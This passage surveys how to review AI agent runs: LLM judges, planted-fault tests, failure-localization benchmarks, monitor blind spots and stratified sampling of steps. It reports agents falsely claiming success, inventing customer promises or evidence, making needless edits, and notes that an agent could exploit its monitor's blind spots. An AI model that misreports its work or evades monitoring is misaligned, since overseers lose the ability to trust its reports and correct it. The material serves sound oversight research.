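Confident closing messages mislead AI judges too. Advani asked five models to distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. None scored above 0.65 AUROC, even with the full task specification. (AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random real success, and 0.5 is guessing.) Three of the judges rated failed runs as more complete when the agent used phrases such as "successfully" than when it admitted failure. Removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but only slightly. It still seems sensible for reviewers to judge the product before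 reading the agent's description of it.

### A judge that flags faults without detecting them

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge can learn from the closing message alone, using a simulated support desk for refund requests. In each correct run, a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and then replies. Software plants one fault in a copy of the run and replays the calls so that the tool outputs match the change. The system will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

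The 400 runs consist of 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A small model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, judged every run in two ways. As a reply-only judge, it saw the request and the final reply. As a step-checking judge, it saw the whole run and was told to check each step against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge flags | Step-checking judge flags |
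|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | | 33% | 0% |

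The reply-only judge flagged about three quarters of the bad refunds, which looks respectable. But it can't have detected anything wrong with them, because it read exactly the same text as it did for the clean runs. Mohammadi brings this out by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. *Paired discrimination* is

Δ = (flag rate on faulty runs) − (flag rate on their clean originals).

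Suppose a tester takes ten clean runs and plants a fault in a copy of each. Judge A flags eight of the faulty copies and eight of the originals. Its recall is 80%, but its paired discrimination is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so its flags don't help tell faulty runs from clean ones. Judge B flags six of the faulty copies and one original. Its recall is lower, at 60%, but its paired discrimination is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it is the more useful judge.

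The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was zero on all four faults that left the reply unchanged. Comparing its 76% recall with its overall false-alarm rate of 33% would have hidden this, because a tester can plant a bad refund only in a run that ends in a refund, and this judge tended to flag refunds of any kind. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed on an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order.

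Splitting the faults by whether they caused a wrong outcome doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or no resolution, and 45% of those that didn't. After pairing, these figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05.

High recall can come from a judge that flags almost everything. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when instructed to check each step. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

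Mohammadi later repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's recall on the four hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although the prompts and replies hadn't changed, and its paired discrimination stayed at zero. The new runs also included a judge that saw every step but had to assess only the reply. Its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was 0.69, versus 1.00 for the judge that had to check each step. It caught every bad refund, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

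### The promise that nobody checked

Checking the agent's steps did not lead the judge model to check the reply to the customer. In one run, the agent handled the refund correctly but then told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool output mentions. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported a clean run with 92% confidence.

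The planted promises came in four wordings. The step-checking judge caught one, a voucher offered as an apology, all 8 times. The other three wordings appeared in 42 runs, and the judge caught the promise in only one. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the promise but accepted it. A review of the steps therefore needs a separate check of the closing message, where the reviewer traces each promise to a tool output, as with any other claim.

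These results come from small models and planted faults, and real failures may show up in the reply more often. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model do the agent's job in 60 runs. A rule checker failed 13 of them, all because the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. Of the other 47 runs, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged 4. Some of those extra flags may be correct, because the rule checker can't detect invented promises.

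The planted refunds are also harder to spot than real ones would be, because the scripted agent's reply gives the authorised amount even when it pays too much. The real agent stated the amount it had paid in all 20 of its refund replies, so the customer would at least have seen a wrong amount.

### Testing the reviewer with good work

Larger models can also find fault with correct work when asked to look for problems. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave coding agents five correct code changes to review and fix, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other 5 runs, Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature. When the agents could use a rule checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

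The instruction to fix the code probably suggested that something was wrong with it, so these rates may be lower for a neutral request. Still, anyone who relies on an AI reviewer should include some work known to be good and count how often the reviewer objects to it. The same test is useful for human reviewers, who may also feel they ought to find something.

### Changed behaviour that passes the tests

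For code, running the tests without reading the patch would miss faults in the SilentSwap part of AgentMonBench. Sun and colleagues took 100 software projects with detailed task documents and used AI to plant five changes of behaviour in each. In their example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct starts to accept answers with a similar meaning. The program still runs and produces a score, but the score no longer measures exact matches.

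The projects' existing tests passed before and after each of the 500 changes. A new test, written for the specific behaviour, passed before the change and failed after it.

A monitor that reads the code alongside the task document may catch the change, because the two contradict each other. Sun and colleagues scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well they explained what had changed. With direct access to the code, Kimi K3 scored 0.69, GLM-5.3 0.68 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.60. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.22 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.13. An evidence graph of the code added at most 0.045 to these scores. It helped more with finding the responsible part of the code, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0.43 to 0.57.

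Every project in SilentSwap contains planted changes, so there are no clean originals to compare with. A monitor that flagged most of the code might do well on the faulty parts, and these scores wouldn't show how often it wrongly flagged the rest.

A reviewer trying a case from the task document can use the same approach as the new tests and pick an input that would give a different result if the code didn't do what the document specifies. For the scoring program, that would be an answer close in meaning to the expected one but not an exact match. Each behaviour takes a few minutes to check, so the reviewer has to choose the ones that matter most.

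### When people overturn automatic scores

Automatic checks can also reject correct work. WebArena-Lite is a benchmark of 165 tasks on simulated websites, and software scores each run on its final answer or the resulting state of the site. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all the tasks in four settings and had people review every run the software marked as failed. The reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 failures (10%), with 9 to 14 in each setting.

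Nobody reviewed the runs that had passed, so the audit measures only runs wrongly marked as failed. The total rate of disagreement may be higher. The reviewers also knew that the software had marked each run as failed, and most of these runs had only one reviewer.

Many of the overturned verdicts involved a correct answer in an unexpected format, or a successful change to the website that the scoring rule missed. In one run, the agent found the right driving time between two places by its fourth step but failed to submit it in a valid form. The reviewers were stricter about unfinished work. In another run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it, and they upheld the failure.

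The agents' own notes would have been a poor basis for these decisions. In the setting with the most successes, 102 runs counted as failures after review, and in 7 of them the agent had claimed 100% progress in its notes. Reviewers could analyse 40 failed runs in which the agent had used up its allowed actions. None of those agents had completed the whole task at any point, and their highest completion averaged 56%.

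Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. OpenAI points out that many of the tests in these benchmarks come from real projects, where they were written to check one particular change. Such a test may reject a different solution that is just as good, so a failed test is a reason to inspect the agent's code, rather than proof that the agent didn't do the job.

### Working code that maintainers reject

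A patch can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. After adjusting for noise in their decisions, METR estimates they would reject about half the patches that passed. Some of these patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

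The adjustment for noise is large because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. Like the clean runs in the support-desk test, these patches show how often a reviewer rejects work that was good enough. Without them, a reader might blame the agents for all the rejections.

The comparison still disadvantages the agents, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback the way a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

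*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 projects helped write, each with its own conditions for merging a patch. One task asks for a single function that prints all warnings. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place, which the maintainers' conditions rule out. The output is correct now, but if someone later changes where the function prints, the warning will be split between two places.

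In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These figures are dated, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

Two of the benchmark's checks are quick enough for a spot-check. A reviewer can run the agent's new tests on the original, broken code; if they pass, they don't test the fix. The reviewer can also list the files the patch changes and ask why each one had to change.

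Maintainers in real projects also approve agents' work less often. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written fixes for performance problems. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged nearly all the approved fixes in both groups. The agents' lower approval rate may reflect worse code, but maintainers often know when an agent wrote a patch and may treat it differently.

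An accepted patch also isn't always evidence of what the agent can do alone. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 717 agent-written changes that researchers read by hand. Reviewers had to get explicitly involved in 15.4% of the merged ones.

### Which faults reach the artifact

A reviewer can detect a fault only if it changes something the reviewer looks at. The reply-only judge had difficulty with the hidden faults because they did not change the reply, and a better model or a more careful person reading the same text would do no better.

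| Fault | Where a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| A refund that the agent announced but never made | The end state |
| Code that contradicts the task document | The product, read alongside the document |
| Working code that doesn't fit the project | The product, if the reviewer knows the project |
| An invented promise to a customer | The closing message, compared with the end state or the log |
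| Deleted files that aren't part of the patch | The end state, compared with an earlier copy |
| A correct refund without an eligibility check | The log |
| A solution copied from the internet | The log |

According to Epoch AI, the FrontierCode 1.1 benchmark scores a run zero if the agent consulted sources that contain the solution. The patch from such a run may be excellent, and it may not show where the agent got the idea.

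Whether these faults matter depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A user who needs one bug fixed may not care how the agent found the fix. A company that lets an agent issue refunds should care about a skipped eligibility check even when the customer was eligible, because the agent may skip it again for a customer who isn't.

Artifact review is therefore a good first check for whether the run did what the user asked, as long as the reviewer looks at the end state and doesn't rely on the closing message. Any fault it reveals also gives the reviewer a specific place to start tracing the cause backward. Even if the review finds no faults, the agent may have broken a rule or done irreversible harm along the way, so the reviewer should then spend the remaining time on the log.

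## Letting a model point to the suspicious step

Before opening a log of several hundred steps, a reviewer can have a model read all of it and name the step that looks wrong. This combines *detection*, which means deciding whether a run failed at all, with *localization*, which means finding the step where it went wrong. If a test or a customer complaint has already shown that the run failed, the reviewer only needs localization. If nobody knows which of a thousand runs failed, the reviewer also needs detection, and a model that finds a plausible error in every run is little help.

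### From 14% in 2025

Zhang and colleagues labelled 184 failed multi-agent runs by hand to create a dataset called Who&When. In 2025 they used it to test three ways of finding the decisive step, mainly with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once. In the second, it reads step by step and stops at the first step it flags as wrong. In the third, it predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

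Zhang and colleagues report that a model did best when it read the log step by step, but it still identified the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would average 11.6%, because about two thirds of the runs had ten steps or fewer. Reading the whole log at once did worse than guessing, at 8.7%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

A model can still help a reviewer if it lands near the mistake rather than on the exact step, and the ranking of the two reading methods changes when near misses count. On the longer Magentic-One runs, a model reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the mistake 43% of the time, compared with 34% when reading step by step, and used about a fifth of the tokens. But 43% is a modest result, because an eleven-step window already covers a third of the median run in that group. The models were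 better at naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct against about 21% for guessing, so a reviewer can at least use their answer to choose whose messages to read first.

Scores have roughly tripled since then. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same runs without giving them the correct answers. The best exact-step score on the Magentic-One runs was 27.6%, from Claude Opus 4.6 reading the log directly. The best score on the shorter runs was 48.4%. Long logs are still difficult, and the best method found the exact step in 24.4% of 86 failed coding runs averaging 120 steps.

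Finding the critical error is hard partly because failed runs contain so many errors. In a sample of 50, Qi and colleagues counted 7.6 errors per run, only one of them critical. Of the others, agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and the rest had no effect. A model can therefore flag a real error and still send the reviewer to the wrong step.

### What the best judges find

Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs released in September 2026, comes from the same team as the 2,518 labelled runs discussed earlier. A judge reads each run in full and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no mistake, so one answer tests both detection and localization. The table gives results for four of the six judges. In each cell, the first figure is for software engineering and the second for computer use. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision (the share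 of flagged runs that had failed) and recall.

| Judge | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% / 32.3% | 48.7% / 53.5% | 82% / 98% | 55% / 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% / 29.9% | 45.8% / 53.2% | 71% / 97% | 48% / 70% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% / 32.2% | 30.7% / 54.2% | 62% / 93% | 34% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% / 24.6% | 17.3% / 41.9% | 32% / 92% | 17% / 51% |

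The best exact scores are 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. Claude Opus 4.6 does badly in software engineering partly because it reported no mistake in two thirds of the failed runs. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a reviewer could get today.

Traverse concludes that detecting a failed run is far easier than locating the step where it went wrong. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 70% in software engineering and 88% in computer use. Those scores are barely better than the 68% and 86% that a rule would get by flagging every run, because half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs in the test had failed. The model judges did much better on the short science runs, where GPT-5.5 caught 30 of 38 failures and wrongly flagged 7 of 64 good runs.

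### What a flag is worth to a reviewer

In about half of failed software runs (48.7%), the first mistake is within three steps of the step GPT-5.5 flags. The average run has 28 steps, so a random seven-step window contains the first mistake at most a quarter of the time. Reading the flagged step and the three steps on either side therefore roughly doubles a reviewer's chance of opening the part of the log that contains the mistake.

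In computer use, the same window contains the first mistake 53.5% of the time. A random window in an average run of 35 steps would contain it at most a fifth of the time. But half of the first mistakes in these runs come by about step 7, so a reviewer who read only the first seven or eight steps would do nearly as well without a model. The flag is more useful in software engineering, where first mistakes come later and are more spread out.

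False flags add to the reading. GPT-5.5's precision in software engineering was 60.9%, so about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine, and precision falls when failures are less common. If 20 of 100 software runs failed, each with a clear first mistake, GPT-5.5 would flag 16 of the failed runs and 44 of the good ones at the rates in the table. Seven-step windows in those 60 runs would total 420 steps and contain about 10 of the 20 first mistakes, or one per 42 steps. Random seven-step windows in all 100 runs would total 700 steps and contain at most 5, or one per 140 steps.

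By this estimate, following the flags makes reading about three times as productive, even though almost three quarters of the flags are false. The estimate assumes that the reviewer will recognise a mistake when they see it and can dismiss a false flag after seven steps, which won't always be possible. It also leaves out the many failures with no clear first mistake.

### A small model trained for the job

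The Traverse team also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to mark each step of a run as right or wrong. It was trained on 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. On held-out runs, Scout located failures far better than the much larger general-purpose judges, and this ability carried over to the science runs, a field that was not in its training data.

The scoring rule used in training is also useful for comparing monitors. About 91% of the steps in the training data are correct, so a model that approved everything would usually be right. To prevent this, the team scored Scout's step labels on failed runs by

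R_step = R_c × R_i,

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the model accepts and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it catches. A model that approves every step has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so it scores 0. Averaging the two would give it 0.5. A monitor that accepts 90% of correct steps and catches 60% of wrong ones scores 0.54.

The team also had Scout choose the best of several attempts at each task. Its choices succeeded on 90.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and 80.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash's. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded on 78.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 75.8% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's on 77.4%. Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench was about five tasks out of 89, and its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash on SWE-bench was three out of 500. This test measures whether a model can tell good runs from bad ones, and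 gives little evidence of whether it can find the bad step.

Part of Scout's advantage in localization may come from learning how these annotators label runs. The general-purpose judges had the annotators' definition of a mistake in their instructions but had not seen thousands of examples of how the annotators applied it. A company that labels its own agents' runs and trains a monitor on them would still benefit from this advantage, but a reviewer with a different idea of what counts as a mistake might benefit less.

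### Giving the model a better view of the log

How a monitor reads the log can matter more than which model it uses. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first arranges a coding run as a tree. Steps that only gather information stay grouped under the current state of the project, and each step that changes something starts a new branch. Given the raw log, three models found wrong steps with 13–17% precision and 16–22% recall. The full tree-based method raised these to 40–45% and 50–55% while using fewer tokens.

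The monitor also needs to see what the agents saw. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared full records of multi-agent runs with records of only the agents' outputs. Including the agents' inputs and context improved the accuracy of failure attribution by up to 76.5%.

Another approach is to have the model look for the mistake in several ways. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, studied 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents, averaging 73 messages. Their system makes three separate reviews of each run:

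- a general reading of the whole run
- a backward check that takes each requirement in the user's question and looks for the point where the agent stopped verifying it
- a forward check that compares the agent's decisions with a minimal plan for answering the question

The model then rereads the messages around each suspected step and chooses one, rather than simply taking a vote. With GPT-5.5, the system found the exact step in 44.9% of runs, compared with 38.3% when the same model read the log once. Its choice fell within the range of messages that annotators considered equally defensible, typically about four messages long, in 58.7% of runs, compared with 51.9% for the single reading. The system uses about four times as many input tokens and takes three and a half minutes per run instead of 40 seconds, but it is still much cheaper than a person's time.

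A monitor that correctly flags a step may still be of little use if it doesn't explain what is wrong there. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi K2.6 and restarted each from the step their system had flagged. The agent reached the correct answer in 37 runs when it got a specific repair instruction, but in only 12 when it got a general request to reconsider. Starting over from the beginning succeeded in 20. The study tested agents, but a human reviewer probably also needs to know why the monitor flagged the step.

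Qi and colleagues propose a method that makes such claims easy to check. For every suspected error, the model has to quote both the agent's wrong commitment and the text it contradicts, such as a line of the task or an earlier tool output. The method discards any suspicion without both quotes. A reviewer can then look up the two passages before deciding whether to read further.

### When the reference labels are wrong

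All of these scores measure agreement with somebody's labels, which can be wrong or debatable. For the content-filter crashes described earlier, for example, the human annotators of Who&When mostly blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues searched all 184 logs and found such a crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 shorter ones.

Those labels may still have some value, because a web-browsing agent may have made a real mistake that kept the run going until the filter stopped it. But a monitor would lose points for correctly reporting the crash and gain them for habitually blaming the web-browsing agent. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 27.6% on this part of the dataset may therefore overstate or understate its ability.

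A method can also score well just by exploiting where the labels tend to be. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines runs in which agents often fail by leaving something out. On one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time, better than any of the methods tested. The labels treat the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, and telling one judge this raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another. Many of the judge's apparent errors therefore came from using a different definition of "decisive". Anyone testing a monitor should first check how well always naming the same position would score.

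People disagree about the exact step too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, three experienced annotators worked independently, and their agreement on the step had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, which is read much like kappa. In 8% of the 120-step coding runs labelled for Qi and colleagues, the three annotators each chose a different step. A monitor can't be expected to match such labels exactly every time, which is another reason to pay more attention to whether it gets within a few steps.

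Researchers can avoid the disagreement by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) uses a dataset called Who&When Pro, whose creators put one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They know which step they changed and that the change altered the outcome. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own, because they interrupt a run that was otherwise going well.

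### Blind spots that agent and monitor share

An agent and its monitor may make the same mistake, especially if they use the same model. If both assume that a program is always installed, the monitor won't flag an agent that doesn't check. These tests involve unintentional mistakes, but an agent trying to get past its monitor could exploit what the monitor misses.

Some evidence suggests that different models fail in similar ways. *CodeTracer* compared five models across 340 categories of coding task, 65 of which none of them could solve. On those, the models behaved similarly, inventing evidence, presenting placeholders as real results or stopping early. This doesn't show that they would overlook the same behaviour in another agent's log, but it is a reason not to treat a second model's approval as fully independent.

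In 44 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, verifiers approved incorrect work. Some accepted an invented fact, and others started from the same inputs as the agent and repeated its wrong decision. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs. They based this estimate on the logs and did not rerun the agents with such a judge.

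This suggests giving the monitor the user's original request and the raw tool outputs, rather than the agent's summary of them. Varying the instructions between reviews can also help. On 300 of their search runs, Liang and colleagues replaced the three kinds of review with three copies of the general one, and the exact-step score fell from 49% to 46%. Using a model from another company is a sensible precaution, but how much it helps is less clear. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ greatly in how readily they flag software runs, but that doesn't show that either catches the errors the other misses.

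### What people do with a flag

Liang and colleagues used a model to flag possible errors when they made their reference labels, because reading every log without guidance was too slow. Claude Opus 4.6 first read each run, along with the correct answer, then proposed a few regions where the error might be and gave a reason for each. Four annotators checked the proposals against the log. They could move the critical step to an earlier decision, change the type of error or reject the proposal, and they wrote the final labels themselves.

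They also discarded 431 of the 1,674 runs that an automatic check had marked as failed, because the answer was acceptable after all, the question was faulty, the log was incomplete, the search tool had failed, or no single step was to blame. A reviewer who uses a monitor on everyday runs will meet all of these cases, and a monitor that must always name a step will name one in each of them.

Only one person labelled each run in this workflow. Without a second label from someone who hadn't seen the proposals, it is hard to tell how much the model influenced the annotators. Traverse's science annotators also saw model suggestions on their screens and were told to verify every step themselves. The judges scored highest on those runs, at up to 63% exact, but those runs were also the shortest, so the suggestions may not explain the higher scores.

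Experiments on other tasks show that people do follow wrong suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where a model had low confidence in its answer. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but made no significant difference on those it got wrong. People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

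Better displays can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. Participants given the usual long list of steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. When a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

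In *AgentGUI* (2026), by contrast, a new log viewer raised accuracy from 80% to 93% and saved time. The study had only eight participants, who had to find information in the log, such as which files the agent had produced. Finding information is easier than judging whether a decision was wrong, though a reviewer following up a flag has to do both.

The content a monitor shows may matter more than its layout. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with several kinds of AI help. The kinds that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only the evidence the model had found, without its verdict, raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

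Nobody in that experiment was reading a long agent log, but the same approach is easy to try in a spot-check. The monitor can show the reviewer the suspicious step and the passage it seems to contradict, and hide its verdict until the reviewer has written down their own.

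## Random steps and how to combine them with targeted checks

Targeted checks of plans, irreversible actions and flagged steps depend on someone's idea of where errors will be. Random sampling can select any step in the log, including those that look routine to both people and monitors. It is a slow way to find one bad step, and is mainly useful for estimating how often an agent errs and how much the targeted checks miss. It also makes a review harder for a saboteur to predict.

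### The chance of opening a bad step

Suppose a run has *N* steps, *k* of them bad, and the reviewer opens *n* at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *N*. Of these, C(*N* − *k*, *n*) contain only good steps. All samples are equally likely, so the chance of opening at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

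If one of a trajectory's *N* steps is bad, a reviewer who reads *n* steps at random has an *n*/*N* chance of opening it, so reading 20 of 200 steps gives a 10% chance. If five steps are bad, the chance of opening at least one rises to about 41%, and the reviewer would have to read 74 steps to reach 90%.

The reviewer also has to recognise the error, and some errors, such as the misplaced pages in the website run, look fine on their own. The chance of finding a single bad step is the chance of opening it multiplied by the chance of recognising it. With several bad steps, multiplying the chance of opening at least one by the chance of recognising it gives too low a figure, because the reviewer may open more than one. The underestimate grows with the number of bad steps. The last column of the table allows for this.

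| Bad steps among 200 | Chance that 20 random steps include one | Chance of recognising one, if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 65% |

Nobody has measured how often people recognise errors in isolated steps of long agent logs. In the approval experiment described earlier, volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests from a short description and 67.5% when they also had the user's instruction and the full log. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives another hint that human judgment is imperfect, though from very few steps. It estimates how promising a run is at a given point by having the agent continue from there. The estimate did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-marked failure steps it tested. A team can measure its own recognition rate by mixing steps with known errors into the sample.

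### Errors that come in bursts

The formula for P holds however the bad steps are arranged, as long as the reviewer draws each step separately. If the reviewer instead reads a block of neighbouring steps, P also depends on the arrangement.

A simple model takes the software engineering error rates from Rahman and colleagues, 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, and treats each step as depending only on the one before it. The long-run share of wrong steps, *e*, then satisfies

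e = 0.404e + 0.030(1 − e),

which gives *e* = 4.8%. Five widely scattered steps include at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵, or about 22%. For five consecutive steps to be clean, the first has to be correct and so does each of the next four, so the chance of an error is 1 − 0.952 × 0.97⁴, or about 16%. In computer use, where 11% of steps are wrong by the same calculation, the figures are 45% and 29%.

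On average, you find as many wrong steps by reading a block of consecutive steps as by reading the same number of scattered ones. But a block is more likely to contain either no wrong steps or several. Five consecutive software engineering steps therefore give a less precise estimate of the error rate than three scattered ones.

The model doesn't account for changes in the error rate over a run, errors that persist through a changed file or a false belief, or the more than half of runs that contain no wrong steps. The 22% therefore applies best to five steps from five different runs. For a block within one run, the true chance of an error is probably below 16%, because errors are concentrated in fewer runs than the model assumes.

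Reading the steps around a random step still makes sense, because they may show why it is wrong. In the software engineering model, 21 scattered steps include an error about 64% of the time, and seven groups of three do so about 54% of the time. Reading in threes is therefore worthwhile if the context raises the reviewer's chance of recognising an error by at least about a fifth. The volunteers' chance rose by half with the full log, but that is much more context than two neighbouring steps.

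Errors the reviewer finds in neighbouring steps belong in the notes. Only the randomly drawn step should count towards the error rate, unless the reviewer also works out the chance of reading each neighbour.

### Why targeted checks can't give an error rate

A reviewer who finds errors in 20 of 100 flagged steps has learned how often flagged steps are wrong. The thousands of unflagged steps could still contain no errors or hundreds, and reading more flagged steps won't show how many.

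The same problem arises when choosing whole runs. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) labelled errors in 6,864 agent runs. For the general tasks, they took 80 runs from each combination of model and harness, 20 with full marks and 60 without. An agent that earned full marks on only 10% of its tasks would still supply 20 perfect runs, which would make up 25% of its sample. Yao and colleagues recorded each run's chance of selection and warn that their raw counts are not estimates of how common the errors are. They also added 676 runs for comparison and coverage, but left these out of the percentages.

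### Weighting what the reviewer finds

A step's *inclusion probability* is the chance, fixed in advance, that the reviewer will select it. If that chance is one in four, each selected step stands for four. The estimate of the total number of wrong steps is therefore

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the selected steps, *yᵢ* is 1 if step *i* is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and *πᵢ* is its inclusion probability. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, credits this method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

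The weighting works because a wrong step is selected with probability *πᵢ* and then adds 1/*πᵢ* to the total, so it adds exactly 1 on average. Every step must have some chance of selection, because no weighting can recover errors in steps the reviewer would never open.

Suppose a reviewer has 40 runs of 200 steps each, or 8,000 steps. Of these, 64 are irreversible actions, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%. A monitor has flagged 400 of the other steps. The reviewer reads all the irreversible actions, a random quarter of the flagged steps, and 150 random steps from the rest.

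| Group | Steps | Read | Wrong | Each read step stands for | Estimated wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 64 | 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Flagged steps | 400 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| All other steps | 7,536 | 150 | 3 | 50.24 | 151 |
| Total | 8,000 | 314 | 27 | | 235 |

The weighted estimate is 235 wrong steps out of 8,000, or 2.9%. The raw share of wrong steps in the sample, 27 out of 314 (8.6%), is about three times too high.

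The random steps also let a reviewer estimate the monitor's recall. Outside the irreversible actions, the monitor flagged about 80 of an estimated 231 wrong steps, or 35%. A reviewer who had read only the flagged steps would have found many errors but would not have known that most were in unflagged steps.

The reviewer has to put each step in one group before drawing the sample. An irreversible action that the monitor also flagged goes in the first group, since the reviewer will read it anyway. Steps the reviewer finds by following a trail, such as the source of a suspicious number, don't count toward the estimate.

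Some steps will remain unclear. Yao and colleagues left 1,467 of their 6,864 runs unclassified because the evidence they inspected didn't support a decision. If the reviewer couldn't judge five more of the 150 ordinary steps, counting them as wrong would raise the estimate from 2.9% to 6.1%, so the result should be reported as that range.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance for a sample drawn separately from each group:

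Var = Σ Wⱼ² (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) Sⱼ² / nⱼ.

Here *Wⱼ* is the group's share of all steps, *Nⱼ* is the number of steps in the group, *nⱼ* is the number of those the reviewer reads, and *Sⱼ*² is the variance within the group of whether a step is right or wrong. The bracket is zero for the irreversible actions because the reviewer reads them all.

In the example, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 5.1%. About 97% of the variance comes from the ordinary steps, where each wrong step found adds 0.6 points to the estimate. The usual approximation behind this interval doesn't work well with only three wrong steps. An exact interval for 3 wrong steps out of 150 is 0.4% to 5.7%, and using it for the ordinary steps gives an overall range of about 1.4% to 6.5%.

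A simple random sample of 314 steps would have a slightly smaller standard error, 0.9 points, but would contain only about nine wrong steps. The combined sample contained 27, about three times as many errors to fix.

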